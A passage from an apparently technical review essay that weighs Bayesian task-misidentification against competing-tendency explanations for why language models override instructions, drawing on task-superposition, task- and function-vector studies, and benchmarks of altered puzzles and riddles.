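Pretrained language models fit the Bayesian ideal less well. The researchers stated the description's precision and reliability in the prompt, yet every model that answered without reasoning relied far less on very precise descriptions than a Bayesian would. With reasoning, most models came close to the ideal. The shortfall without reasoning could reflect either poor inference or a competing default, so it doesn't support one account over the other.

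### An answer that suits both tasks

The two accounts can make different predictions when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose a prompt asks for the name of an animal in German, but the model tends to answer in English. The possible answers include "Hund", "Dog" and "Tiger", which is spelled the same in both languages.

| | "Hund" | "Dog" | "Tiger" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answering in German | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
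| Answering in English | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Equal average of the two | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
| Equal weighting of log-probabilities | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

A model that is unsure between the tasks averages their distributions. If $w$ is the posterior probability of the German task,

$$p(y)=w\,p_A(y)+(1-w)\,p_B(y).$$

An average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so no answer can become more probable than it is under the task that favours it most. "Tiger" has a probability of 0.09 under both tasks, so it stays at 0.09 whatever $w$ is.

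Two tendencies that each add to the logits combine differently. Logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant that softmax removes, so adding weighted log-scores gives

$$p(y)\propto p_A(y)^{w}\,p_B(y)^{1-w}.$$

With equal weights, "Hund" and "Dog" each receive a score of $\sqrt{0.90\times0.01}\approx0.095$, and "Tiger" receives $\sqrt{0.09\times0.09}=0.09$. Dividing by the total of about 0.28 gives the last row of the table. "Tiger" gains because it has 0.09 under both tendencies, while each of the other answers has only 0.01 under one of them. "Tiger" gains even with unequal weights. If the German side has a weight of 0.43, as in the earlier example, it still rises to about 0.31.

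Such a rise would not by itself show that the model was in conflict. The model might also be assigning some probability to a compromise task, such as "give a word that works in both languages". If it gave that task a posterior of about a quarter and split the rest evenly, averaging would produce almost exactly the last row of the table. Nguyen and colleagues' ideal predictor shows that inference alone can also produce a compromise in another way. When the answer is a single number and the aim is a small squared error, the best answer can lie between the two tasks' predictions.

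The absence of a rise wouldn't rule out conflict either. One tendency might suppress the other completely, which would leave "Tiger" at 0.09. The network might also combine the two signals in an early layer and then transform the result so much in later layers that neither formula describes the output.

This comparison is impossible in the persona experiments because the only measured answers were "Yes" and "No". One answer gains whatever the other loses, and there is no third answer to watch.

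### Several tasks in one prompt

In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether a model can spread its predictions across more than one task. They mixed examples of three or four tasks in one prompt, with 20 examples of each in random order. In one set, the tasks were to add two numbers and give the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. For 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of about 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, leaving about 0.02 for everything else. The researchers call this task superposition. On each of the four sets of tasks, Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B all gave an appreciable median probability to the answers of at least two tasks.

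Averaging predicts results like those for 91 + 83, since nearly all the probability goes to answers that fit one of the tasks. In a harder set, where the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word in upper or lower case, much more of the probability went to answers that fit none of them. Xiong and colleagues did not track answers that fit two tasks equally well, so their results can't show whether such answers become more likely.

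Although each task had the same number of examples, the pretrained models gave some tasks more weight than others, and these tasks differed between models. Larger models in the Qwen-1.5 family followed the proportions of examples more closely. A small network that the researchers trained from scratch to copy a particular character from a string of eight also followed them more closely. Each of its training prompts contained only one task, but when a test prompt took half its examples from each of two tasks, the network split its probability about evenly between them. When the researchers varied the proportions, the probabilities changed accordingly.

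We would not expect a Bayesian who assumes that one task produced the whole prompt to match the proportions. If each example is ten times more likely under its own task than under the other, 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other give odds of $10^{4}$ to 1 for the majority task, so its answer should be almost certain. A Bayesian would give that answer about 60 per cent only by assuming that the task changes at random from example to example, which never happened in this network's training. Superposition is therefore better evidence that models can average over tasks than that the weights they use are posterior probabilities.

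Xiong and colleagues also found that the task vector from a mixed prompt lay between the vectors for the separate tasks. When they inserted a blend of the separate vectors, Llama-3 8B produced both answers, but its output was more often irrelevant and followed the proportions less regularly than with a mixed prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that the function vector of a whole prompt is roughly a weighted sum of its examples' contributions. Both findings suggest that models combine signals before the output, which is one reason to be cautious about the "Tiger" comparison.

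After the first generated token, a model in superposition usually continues with a single task, which Xiong and colleagues call generation collapse. On the Bayesian account, this happens because the token joins the prompt and becomes evidence about the task. An answer that begins with a French number word, for example, almost certainly belongs to the French task. A complete answer can therefore reflect only one task even if the model initially gave substantial probability to both tasks' answers. To detect this, researchers need the probabilities at the point where the two answers first differ.

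### Averaging over tasks or selecting one

A model that selects one task, instead of averaging over several, predicts as if the most probable task were certain:

$$h^*=\arg\max_h p(h\mid\text{prompt}),\qquad p(y\mid\text{prompt})=p(y\mid h^*).$$

In the earlier example, selection would produce the familiar answer in every sample, while averaging would produce the instructed answer in about 43 per cent of samples. Telling them apart requires samples from the model's unaltered distribution. Many systems always take the most probable token or exaggerate the differences between probabilities, and both practices make averaging look like selection.

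The samples should also come from one prompt at a time. A model that selects may need more evidence on some prompts than on others before it switches, and pooling the prompts would turn many sudden switches into one smooth curve. Bigelow and colleagues, who saw sharp switches in GPT-3.5's continuations of coin-flip sequences, suspect that other researchers have missed similar switches by averaging over many samples.

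McClelland describes another policy, probability matching, in which a decision-maker chooses each option with a probability equal to its posterior probability. People and other animals often behave more like this than like maximisers, who always choose the most likely option, although maximising gives more correct answers. On one-word answers, matching yields the same 43 per cent as averaging. Matching and averaging are hard to tell apart in a language model, even in principle, because the network computes the same distribution each time it receives the same prompt, and randomness enters only when the system draws a token.

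Transformers can learn to average very precisely. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes ideal averaging in a simple case, where balls of several types come from one of the urns used in training. A "memorizing predictor" estimates the next ball's type by averaging over those urns, weighting each by its posterior probability.

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, measured how close a network can come to such an ideal. In one experiment, a hidden rule pairs each of 16 numbers with another number. The rule is equally likely to be a rotation, which shifts every number by the same amount and wraps around at the end, or any one-to-one mapping. One example fits both kinds of rule equally well, so for a new number an ideal averager gives the rotation's answer a probability of $0.5+0.5/15\approx0.53$ and divides the rest among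 the 14 other unused numbers. After three examples that fit a rotation, the probability of a rotation is 0.995.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters, trained on this task, matched the uncertainty of the ideal predictions to within 0.12 bits on average. On a related task, in which applying the rule twice restores the original symbol, the gap was 0.01 bits. ("Model selection" in the paper's title means weighing kinds of rule against one another, which is averaging in the sense used here.) The network failed completely on rotations when the researchers relabelled the symbols for every sequence, so it had not learned Bayesian reasoning as a general ability. Frontier language models showed the right pattern, but their errors were about 55 times larger, although these were rough measurements.

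Repeated sampling can show whether a model's output is graded or all-or-nothing, but competing tendencies can also produce either pattern. Both answers would appear across samples if the tendencies' scores were added together, but only one would appear if one tendency suppressed the other.

### Interference in a single Bayesian observer

Psychologists met the same ambiguity in the flanker task, which Eriksen and Eriksen introduced to study selective attention. Participants press one lever if the middle letter of a row is H or K, and another if it is F or C. The three identical letters on each side, called flankers, don't affect which response is correct, but people respond more slowly when the flankers are assigned to the other lever. The review *Stimulus-Response Conflict Tasks and Their Use in Clinical Psychology* reports a consensus that this delay comes mainly from competition between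 responses, because such flankers briefly activate the wrong one.

Yu, Dayan and Cohen (2009), in *Dynamics of Attentional Selection under Conflict*, explained the interference as rational inference by a single observer. In one of their two models, the observer is biased toward expecting neighbouring letters to be compatible, and in the other, the observer is uncertain about the letters' positions.

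A simplified example of the compatibility bias, again with invented numbers, shows how this works. The observer expects the middle letter and the flankers to agree nine times out of ten. The flankers are plainly F and the middle letter is H. After a brief glance, the blurred shape in the middle favours H by only 4 to 1. The log odds for H are

$$-2.20+1.39=-0.81,$$

a probability of 0.31, so a hurried response will probably be wrong. A longer look strengthens the evidence to 100 to 1. The log odds become $-2.20+4.61=2.41$ and the probability of H rises to 0.92. In the experiments, too, the flankers interfere most on trials with fast responses, as Liu, Yu and Holmes (2009), in *Dynamical analysis of Bayesian inference models for the Eriksen task*, note.

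This observer briefly favours the wrong response, as the response-competition account predicts, but it has no habit working against an instruction. Its mistake comes from a prior that doesn't suit the experiment. McClelland similarly says of perception in general that a person's estimates may be valid in ordinary life and still mislead in a laboratory where the experimenter chooses the stimuli differently. An altered puzzle could put a language model in the same position if nearly every similar text in its training data was the original puzzle.

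The two explanations may describe the same process. *Dynamics of Attentional Selection under Conflict* includes a simplified model that uses a measure of conflict in place of an explicit estimate of compatibility, and suggests that a brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex may supply that measure. Detecting conflict would then be one step in the inference. *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times* presents a later Bayesian model that treats the flankers as cues to the context, which is closer to how a familiar puzzle might suggest a familiar task.

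Flanker experiments are a poorer guide to what happens when a model reasons for longer. A participant who waits gets more evidence from the screen, but a language model that writes a long chain of reasoning has only the original prompt and the text it has already produced. If it misidentifies the task early, later steps may therefore build on the mistake.

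## Task vectors and function vectors: how a model carries the task it has inferred

Task vectors and function vectors are candidates for the internal state that the misidentification account requires. Two research groups found them independently in 2023. But nearly all the evidence about them comes from prompts that the model handles correctly, so using them to explain overrides takes several further steps.

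### Copying a hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model deals with demonstrations in two steps. The earlier layers compress the demonstrations $S$ into a task vector $\theta(S)$, and the later layers apply it to the new input $x$:

$$T([S,x])=f(x;\theta(S)).$$

Here $T$ is the output of the whole model and $f$ is the work of the later layers. In an ordinary run, every layer has access to both the demonstrations and the new input, so the researchers had to separate the two steps artificially. For the task of naming a country's capital, the procedure works like this:

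1. Write some demonstrations and end with a dummy query, such as "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, France → Paris, Peru →". The dummy keeps information about the real test country out of the vector.
2. Run the model and store the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Egypt →" alone. At layer $L$, replace the arrow's residual stream with the stored vector.
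4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the model answers "Cairo".

The researchers chose $L$ by trying different layers on a separate set of examples. The best layer was somewhere in the middle of the network in every model.

LLaMA 13B named the right capital 17 per cent of the time when the prompt contained only a country and an arrow. It reached 84 per cent with the task vector and 86 per cent with demonstrations. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the vector preserved about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that demonstrations gave. Some combinations of task and model did much worse. For example, Pythia 2.8B translated English words into Spanish with 76 per cent accuracy from demonstrations but only 26 per cent from the vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if it performs nearly as well as demonstrations and better than a zero-shot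 prompt, which has no demonstrations. By this criterion, a vector formed for capitals in LLaMA 13B but not for Spanish translation in Pythia 2.8B.

Vectors for the same task also resembled one another, even when they came from different demonstrations and dummy queries. When Hendel and colleagues converted LLaMA 13B's vector for the capital task directly into vocabulary, the top words included "Paris", "capital" and "cities". The same conversion in Pythia 12B gave mostly single letters and words like "the" and "in", so this method does not always make a vector's contents readable.

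In one experiment, the prompt's demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense ("go → went"), and the researchers injected a vector for the "-ing" form. Without the injection, the model gave the past tense 96 per cent of the time. With it, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time, although the demonstrations were still available to the later layers. For two other pairs of tasks, the injected task won in 77 and 78 per cent of cases. So the later layers rely mainly on the vector rather than directly on the demonstrations. However, the injection erased the state in which the model would have stored the demonstrated task, so the experiment can't show what happens when states for two tasks are present together.

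### Finding the attention heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring task information to the end of the prompt. They first collected prompts $P_t$ that demonstrate a task $t$ and that the model answers correctly. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they averaged the output at the last token over these prompts:

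$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a_{\ell j}(p).$$

They then shuffled the labels in the demonstrations. A shuffled prompt for capitals might read "Japan → Santiago, Chile → Paris, France → Tokyo, Egypt →". It still contains countries and capitals, but no longer shows how they belong together. While the model processed such a prompt $\tilde p$, the researchers replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

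$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p)=f(\tilde p\mid a_{\ell j}:=\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$

CIE stands for causal indirect effect. To take invented numbers, if the probability of "Cairo" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's effect on this prompt is 0.06. Averaging over many prompts and all tasks gives each head a single score. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, the researchers took the ten heads with the highest scores. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

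$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal A}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

The set of heads $\mathcal A$ is the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The researchers added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network.

With the capital vector, a model that saw only a country's name gave the right capital 83 per cent of the time. This figure covers only countries whose capitals the model got right with ten demonstrations, so it measures how well the vector triggers an ability the model already has. Averaged over six tasks, function vectors raised GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent and Llama 2 70B's from 8 to 84 per cent. Adding the average of the whole hidden state, without selecting heads, raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5 per cent. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J completed "When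 you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the capital vector it completed the sentence with Amsterdam.

Function vectors may work partly by making certain words more likely. Converted into vocabulary, the capital vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test how much this explains, Todd and colleagues constructed other vectors that favoured the same 100 words to the same degree. Such a vector reached 58 per cent for capitals, so favouring the right kind of word may account for much of the effect there. For antonyms, it reached only 5 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the real function vector. Function vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger further computation and don't simply raise the logits of likely answers.

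Some vectors can even be combined arithmetically. To get a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list, the researchers calculated

$$v_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{last copy}}+v_{\text{first capital}}-v_{\text{first copy}}.$$

GPT-J performed this task with 60 per cent accuracy using the combined vector and 32 per cent using ten demonstrations. The same arithmetic gave only 7 per cent accuracy for antonyms.

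The test closest to an override used the sentence opening 'The word "x" can be understood as a synonym for'. After the researchers added the antonym vector, GPT-J produced the antonym 53 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent, even though the text called for a synonym. Adding a vector doesn't erase the model's existing state, so whatever the text had contributed was still present. The result could mean that the vector changed which task the model had identified, or that it overpowered a task the model had identified correctly.

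Function vectors can also be built from heads chosen in another way. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, estimated what each head would contribute on average and selected the heads whose contributions differed most from that estimate. The resulting vectors transferred tasks about as well as vectors built from heads chosen by causal effect, and the selection needed only one forward pass.

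### Vectors from instructions

Both original methods start from demonstrations, but an override involves an instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended Todd's method to prompts that give an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", and then a country. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote candidate instructions for about 50 tasks, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each.

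An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they used three other kinds of uninformative prompt: strings of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability as the instruction, passages of ordinary text, and instructions for other tasks. They scored the heads as before and took the top 20 for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations. Their main experiments used the pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

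The instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. They were weaker than demonstration vectors, but the tests differed, since the demonstration vectors had to restore performance on prompts with shuffled labels. Individual heads also had larger causal effects for demonstrations than for instructions, which suggests that information from an instruction is distributed more widely across the network.

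The two sets of 20 top heads shared only 7 heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. These overlaps are small but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 heads from models of this size would share fewer than one on average. So instructions and demonstrations rely on partly overlapping mechanisms.

Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from heads selected with one kind of prompt, demonstrations or instructions, and those heads' average outputs on the other kind. These mixed vectors all did worse than vectors whose heads and outputs came from the same kind of prompt. Heads selected with instructions were usually more useful for building demonstration vectors than heads selected with demonstrations were for building instruction vectors. The researchers infer that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability, and that following instructions uses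 heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations.

Adding the instruction vector and the demonstration vector together usually worked better than adding either alone. In some models, though, adding one of them twice worked about as well as adding both. Part of the benefit therefore comes from adding a larger vector, which weakens the evidence that the two contain different information.

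Post-training made instruction vectors more effective. The researchers compared four training stages of OLMo-2, whose developers released its intermediate versions. Accuracy with instruction vectors rose after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and again after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. Demonstration vectors worked in all four versions. Instruction vectors from post-trained models also improved three of the corresponding base models, in some cases almost as much as the post-trained ones. In the Llama-3.2 base models, they had little effect or slightly harmed performance.

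### Two task signals in one prompt

If some heads carry the task from an instruction and others carry the task from demonstrations, a prompt in which the two disagree could produce two task signals at once. Suppose an instruction asks for each country's capital, but the demonstrations give its currency. One group of heads could add a vector for capitals to the residual stream while another adds a vector for currencies.

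It would then be misleading to say simply that the model had inferred one task. The later layers might combine the two signals into a single estimate, as Bayesian inference combines two pieces of evidence, and the misidentification account could still be right about the outcome. Or they might keep both signals active until the output, which would look much more like conflict, though between two task representations rather than between a task and a habit.

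The experiment only hints at which of these happens. The heads that instructions and demonstrations share tend to be in later layers, and their outputs for the two kinds of prompt are more alike there, as would be expected if the signals converge as the model approaches its answer. But the instruction and the demonstrations always specified the same task in these tests, so Davidson and colleagues did not measure what happens when the two specify different tasks.

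The result also applies directly to only some overrides. In the altered rabbit puzzle, the familiar task comes from the puzzle's resemblance to a famous text, not from demonstrations in the prompt. The heads that respond to demonstrations may or may not respond to such a resemblance. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that the small overlap shows only that their method didn't find a common representation of a task, not that the model has none.

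### When the task state is present

Researchers can identify the task from many places in a prompt, but only a few of those places hold a state that makes the model perform it. Li, Campbell and colleagues (*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, 2025) compared these two kinds of information in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Their prompts were questions and answers with the same labels and punctuation throughout. At each label or punctuation token, they trained a simple classifier to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated and tried to extract a task vector with Hendel's method.

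After at least one full example, the classifier was almost always right, whichever formatting token it used. Its accuracy stayed high even among tasks that shared a vocabulary. Vectors from the colon just before an answer let the model perform the task on a zero-shot prompt, but vectors from the other formatting tokens mostly had no effect. The researchers describe the information the classifier detects as inert, and the information in the vectors that work as active and "just-in-time".

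A probe may find the instructed task in a model's activations even when the model gives the familiar answer. This result is not enough to support the conflict account, which holds that the model registered the instruction but a competing task then overrode it. The model could represent the instructed task in an inert form throughout and still form an active state for the familiar task just before answering.

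The distinction between inert and active representations is not perfectly sharp. In some tests, vectors from other tokens partly worked when Li and colleagues inserted them at the colon, and classifiers trained on the inert states also worked on the active ones. An inert representation may therefore be a weaker or differently placed version of the active one.

The active state can also cover only part of a task. When a prompt asked for several different operations in a row, the vector from the colon usually triggered only the first. The model formed states for the later operations at the commas before them. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning may also re-form its task state at several points, so a single measurement at the end of the prompt could miss when it adopts the familiar task.

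### What a single vector can hold

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, suggest that an injected task vector works like one blended demonstration. In their simplified transformer, which must learn a linear mapping from examples, the state at an arrow is a weighted sum of the example inputs and outputs. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the inputs and outputs as columns and $\beta$ contains the weights, the vector has the form

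$$z_{\text{tv}}=\begin{bmatrix}\alpha_1X\beta\\ \alpha_2Y\beta\end{bmatrix},$$

where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are constants. The top half acts as the input of a single demonstration and the bottom half as its output. Write these as $x_{\text{tv}}$ and $y_{\text{tv}}$. For a new input $x$, one step of learning from this demonstration gives a prediction proportional to

$$y_{\text{tv}}\,(x_{\text{tv}}^{\top}x).$$

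The term in brackets is a single number, so every prediction is a multiple of $y_{\text{tv}}$. The predictor therefore has rank one and cannot represent a mapping whose outputs point in several independent directions.

Dong and colleagues designed a set of one-to-one mappings that no rank-one predictor can solve, and report that task vectors also fail on these in real language models. Injecting several vectors into a prompt that also contained demonstrations gave better results across a range of tasks. The derivation strictly applies only to the simplified network, because later layers of a real model can do much more with a vector than multiply it. But if it roughly holds for real models, injecting a task vector is like adding a piece of evidence about the task, whereas Bigelow and colleagues treated steering as a change in the prior.

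Li and colleagues found a similar limit in counting tasks. Gemma models counted the colours or fruits in a list more accurately when given more demonstrations, but even with 32 demonstrations, the extracted vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy. The researchers suspect that such tasks depend on information stored across several tokens or layers. If so, a model can represent a task without storing it in any one vector.

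A task can also have separable components. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate heads behind the two abilities that Pan and colleagues had distinguished. They define recognition narrowly, as identifying which labels are possible answers, for example "positive" and "negative". A recognition head's output lies largely in the directions that correspond to the label words, while a learning head favours the correct label over the others.

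In Llama3-8B, the researchers removed the top 3 per cent of heads of each kind and averaged the effects over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were possible labels fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 20. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30 per cent, but most answers were still possible labels.

A model that overrides an instruction often still recognizes the task in this narrow sense. A model that ignores flipped sentiment labels still answers "positive" or "negative", and a model that gives Fibonacci numbers for infertile rabbits still answers with a number of rabbits. In such cases the error would lie in how the model maps inputs to answers. A defender of the misidentification account therefore has to specify which part of the task the model got wrong. Even if a model's recognition heads are working normally, it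 may not have identified the instructed task.

### Correct answers without the rule

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) shows why a model's answers can be a misleading guide to the task it has inferred. The researchers gave models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 labelled examples of an artificial rule. Each example was an item with several attributes, each low, medium or high. A rule might require two particular attributes to have certain levels, or at least two of three. The researchers made sure that the examples fitted only one rule, so ambiguity could not explain a failure to find it.

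The models often labelled new items accurately but did poorly when asked to state the rule. Their rules tended to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many levels. Telling a model the relevant attributes and their correct levels helped considerably, but adding one unnecessary level could undo much of the benefit. Training the models on labelling and stating rules together helped, but letting them reason before they stated the rule did not reliably help.

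The models may have predicted the labels from an approximate rule, or from similarity to the examples, without representing the true rule. Or they may have represented the true rule internally but been unable to put it into words. The experiment compares the models' answers with the rules they stated and doesn't examine their internal representations, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

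In either case, correct answers are weak evidence that a model has inferred exactly the intended task. Likewise, a model that overrides an instruction may give the correct answer for the familiar task without having inferred that task, because a strong association could produce the same words. Asking the model which task it was performing would not resolve this, since these models were poor at describing rules they could apparently apply.

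### When transfer fails

These methods work much better on some models and tasks than on others. Davidson and colleagues' instruction vectors, applied at a fixed depth of one third of the network, did little for the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B model, probably because that depth was wrong for it. Todd and colleagues' vector for putting verbs into the past tense worked on only about 20 per cent of zero-shot prompts, compared with 83 per cent for their capitals vector. Li and colleagues had partial success with vectors from the start of a question in some Qwen3 models, but vectors from that position mostly failed in Gemma.

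A successful transfer shows that the vector was sufficient to trigger the task in that setting. A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the model may have had no state for the task, it may have spread the state over several tokens, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer. An experimenter who finds no vector for the instructed task during an override therefore cannot conclude that the model failed to identify the task. They would first have to show that the same method finds the vector on a matched prompt where the model follows the instruction.

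### From function vectors to misidentification

These findings make the misidentification account more plausible by showing that models have something like a "current task". The argument from function vectors to misidentified tasks has five premises:

1. A prompt that specifies a task leads the model to form a state that represents the task apart from the particular input.
2. This state causes the model to perform the task.
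3. Instructions produce such states, as demonstrations do.
4. The model arrives at the state by weighing candidate tasks against the whole prompt.
5. In an override, the active state when the model answers is the one for the familiar task, and there is no active state for the instructed task.

If all five are true, the model overrides the instruction because it has inferred the wrong task.

The evidence for a separate task state is good, at least for simple tasks with short answers. Hendel and colleagues used dummy queries to keep the tested input out of the vector, and found that vectors from different prompts for the same task were similar. The counting tasks, however, show that not every task yields a single compact vector.

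The causal claim also has good support, because injecting the vectors makes models perform tasks, and removing the heads that Yang, Cho and Inoue identified makes performance collapse. It is still uncertain how closely a run with an injected vector resembles an ordinary one. A function vector combines average outputs from many successful prompts and enters the network at a single layer, so it may be a stronger or cleaner signal than any one prompt produces.

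The support is partial for instructions. Davidson and colleagues obtained working vectors, but these were weaker and came from short descriptions of simple tasks. The instructions that models override often have a different form. "Do not say Paris" restricts the answer to a task, and "permanently infertile" changes one condition of a problem. Neither is much like "Map a country to its capital city", so the same method may not work for them.

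The vectors fall well short of showing that the model weighs candidate tasks. Li and colleagues found that vectors taken after more demonstrations worked better on 12 of 14 tasks. This would happen if the model were accumulating evidence, but also if it simply averaged its demonstrations, since averaging more of them produces a less noisy vector. A posterior assigns a weight to every candidate task, whereas a function vector for naming capitals shows only how to trigger that one. The vector's length isn't a reliable measure of confidence either, because with more demonstrations the vectors tended to become shorter in Gemma and longer in some Qwen3 models.

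These studies provide almost no evidence for the last premise, on which the whole argument depends. Todd and colleagues, and later Davidson and colleagues, built their vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly. Prompts with shuffled labels cause errors, but they contain no consistent rival task. In the two tests that did set one task against another, the researchers supplied the winning vector themselves. The nearest evidence from natural failures is the weak activity that Yang, Li and colleagues found in task-encoding heads, but that activity fits either account.

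A conflict theorist can accept the first three premises. When a model overrides an instruction, the rival tendency might itself be a function vector for the familiar task, competing with a weaker one for the instructed task. To distinguish this from misidentification, researchers would have to extract the task state from a prompt on which the model overrides its instruction, insert it into another prompt, and see which task the model performs there.

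## Overrides that look like a misidentified task: altered puzzles and repeated examples

The misidentification account is most plausible for prompts in which something other than the instruction points to a different task. In an altered puzzle, this is the wording of the famous original, and in a long conversation it can be a series of earlier replies that all break the instruction. The model's output would be right for the other task, so the model seems to have mistaken one task for the other. The conflict account can also explain both kinds of case, though, and some details of the experiments favour it.

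### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can all of them end up the same colour? They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one, and then all of them are maroon.

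*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* contains 97 such pairs, each a well-known puzzle and a lightly edited version with an obvious answer. Human annotators graded answers from ten models, the newest being OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Every model did worse on the easy versions. The gap ranged from 13 percentage points for o3 (88 per cent on the originals, 74 per cent on the easy versions) to 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro (79 and 18 per cent).

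These failures count as overrides only if the models could solve the easy versions. To check this, the researchers moved 64 of the easy puzzles to unfamiliar settings and kept the logic the same. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch to a third team whenever they meet a fan of a different team. All nine models in this test did better on the new versions, by 5 to 19 points. Six of them scored as follows.

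| Model | Original puzzle (%) | Easy version, familiar wording (%) | Easy version, new setting (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

So inability doesn't explain all of the failures. However, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the new versions and may have made some of them clearer, which could account for part of the gain. The recovery also fits both accounts. A prompt about football fans gives the model little reason to infer the chameleon puzzle on the misidentification account, while on the conflict account the prompt lacks the cue that would activate the memorised solution.

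The annotators checked solutions from eight models for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle, and found them in 34 to 80 of each model's 97 solutions. Between 14 and 40 solutions per model were wrong and almost identical to the solution of the original. Some correct solutions also used reasoning from the original, so accuracy alone understates how often a model works on the wrong puzzle. For example, o1 correctly said that the 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons could all become maroon, but it used the algebraic argument from the hard puzzle and never mentioned that the purple and yellow ones could simply pair up.

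In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found much the same with 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants, which they wrote by hand so that the familiar answer would be wrong. Whenever a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer, they reworded the puzzle to exclude it. They tested eleven models, six of them closed models released between October 2024 and May 2025. The best systems solved the originals almost perfectly but did much worse on the variants, mostly because they reproduced stock solutions or overcomplicated the problem. Among the five open models, correct answers ranged from 33 for Mistral 7B to 74 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Prompts that asked for more structured thinking helped, but models still did worse on the variants than on the originals.

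### Riddles without a trick

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. If he rides out on Monday instead, the question needs no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 such pairs, each with a genuine riddle and a look-alike that has a literal answer. They gave each item ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 84.9 per cent of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the look-alikes. In 90.8 per cent of their errors on the look-alikes, they applied a trick or a non-literal reading.

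One hundred people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5 per cent on the riddles and 80.5 per cent on the look-alikes. This comparison is not fully direct, because each person answered three items of each kind in one sitting and could notice that some were straightforward, whereas the models received each item in a separate conversation. The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. For this question, people who know the riddle by heart would be a better comparison, because a familiar text is supposed to mislead the model.

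To measure familiarity, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the look-alike. The misidentification account predicts this result if a memorised text has a high prior, and the conflict account also predicts it if a memorised answer exerts a stronger pull.

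Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that the models are making a rational inference, since texts that look like riddles nearly always need a clever answer. They reply that calling the inference rational changes nothing, because either way the models don't evaluate the content of the problem. This seems too strong, given their own figures. The models used inventive reasoning on 82.7 per cent of the riddles and 49.7 per cent of the look-alikes, although the two differ by only a few words. So the changed words did influence the models, though often not enough to prevent inventive reasoning. A Bayesian with a strong prior for riddles would behave this way, and so would a model in which a habit competes with the literal reading.

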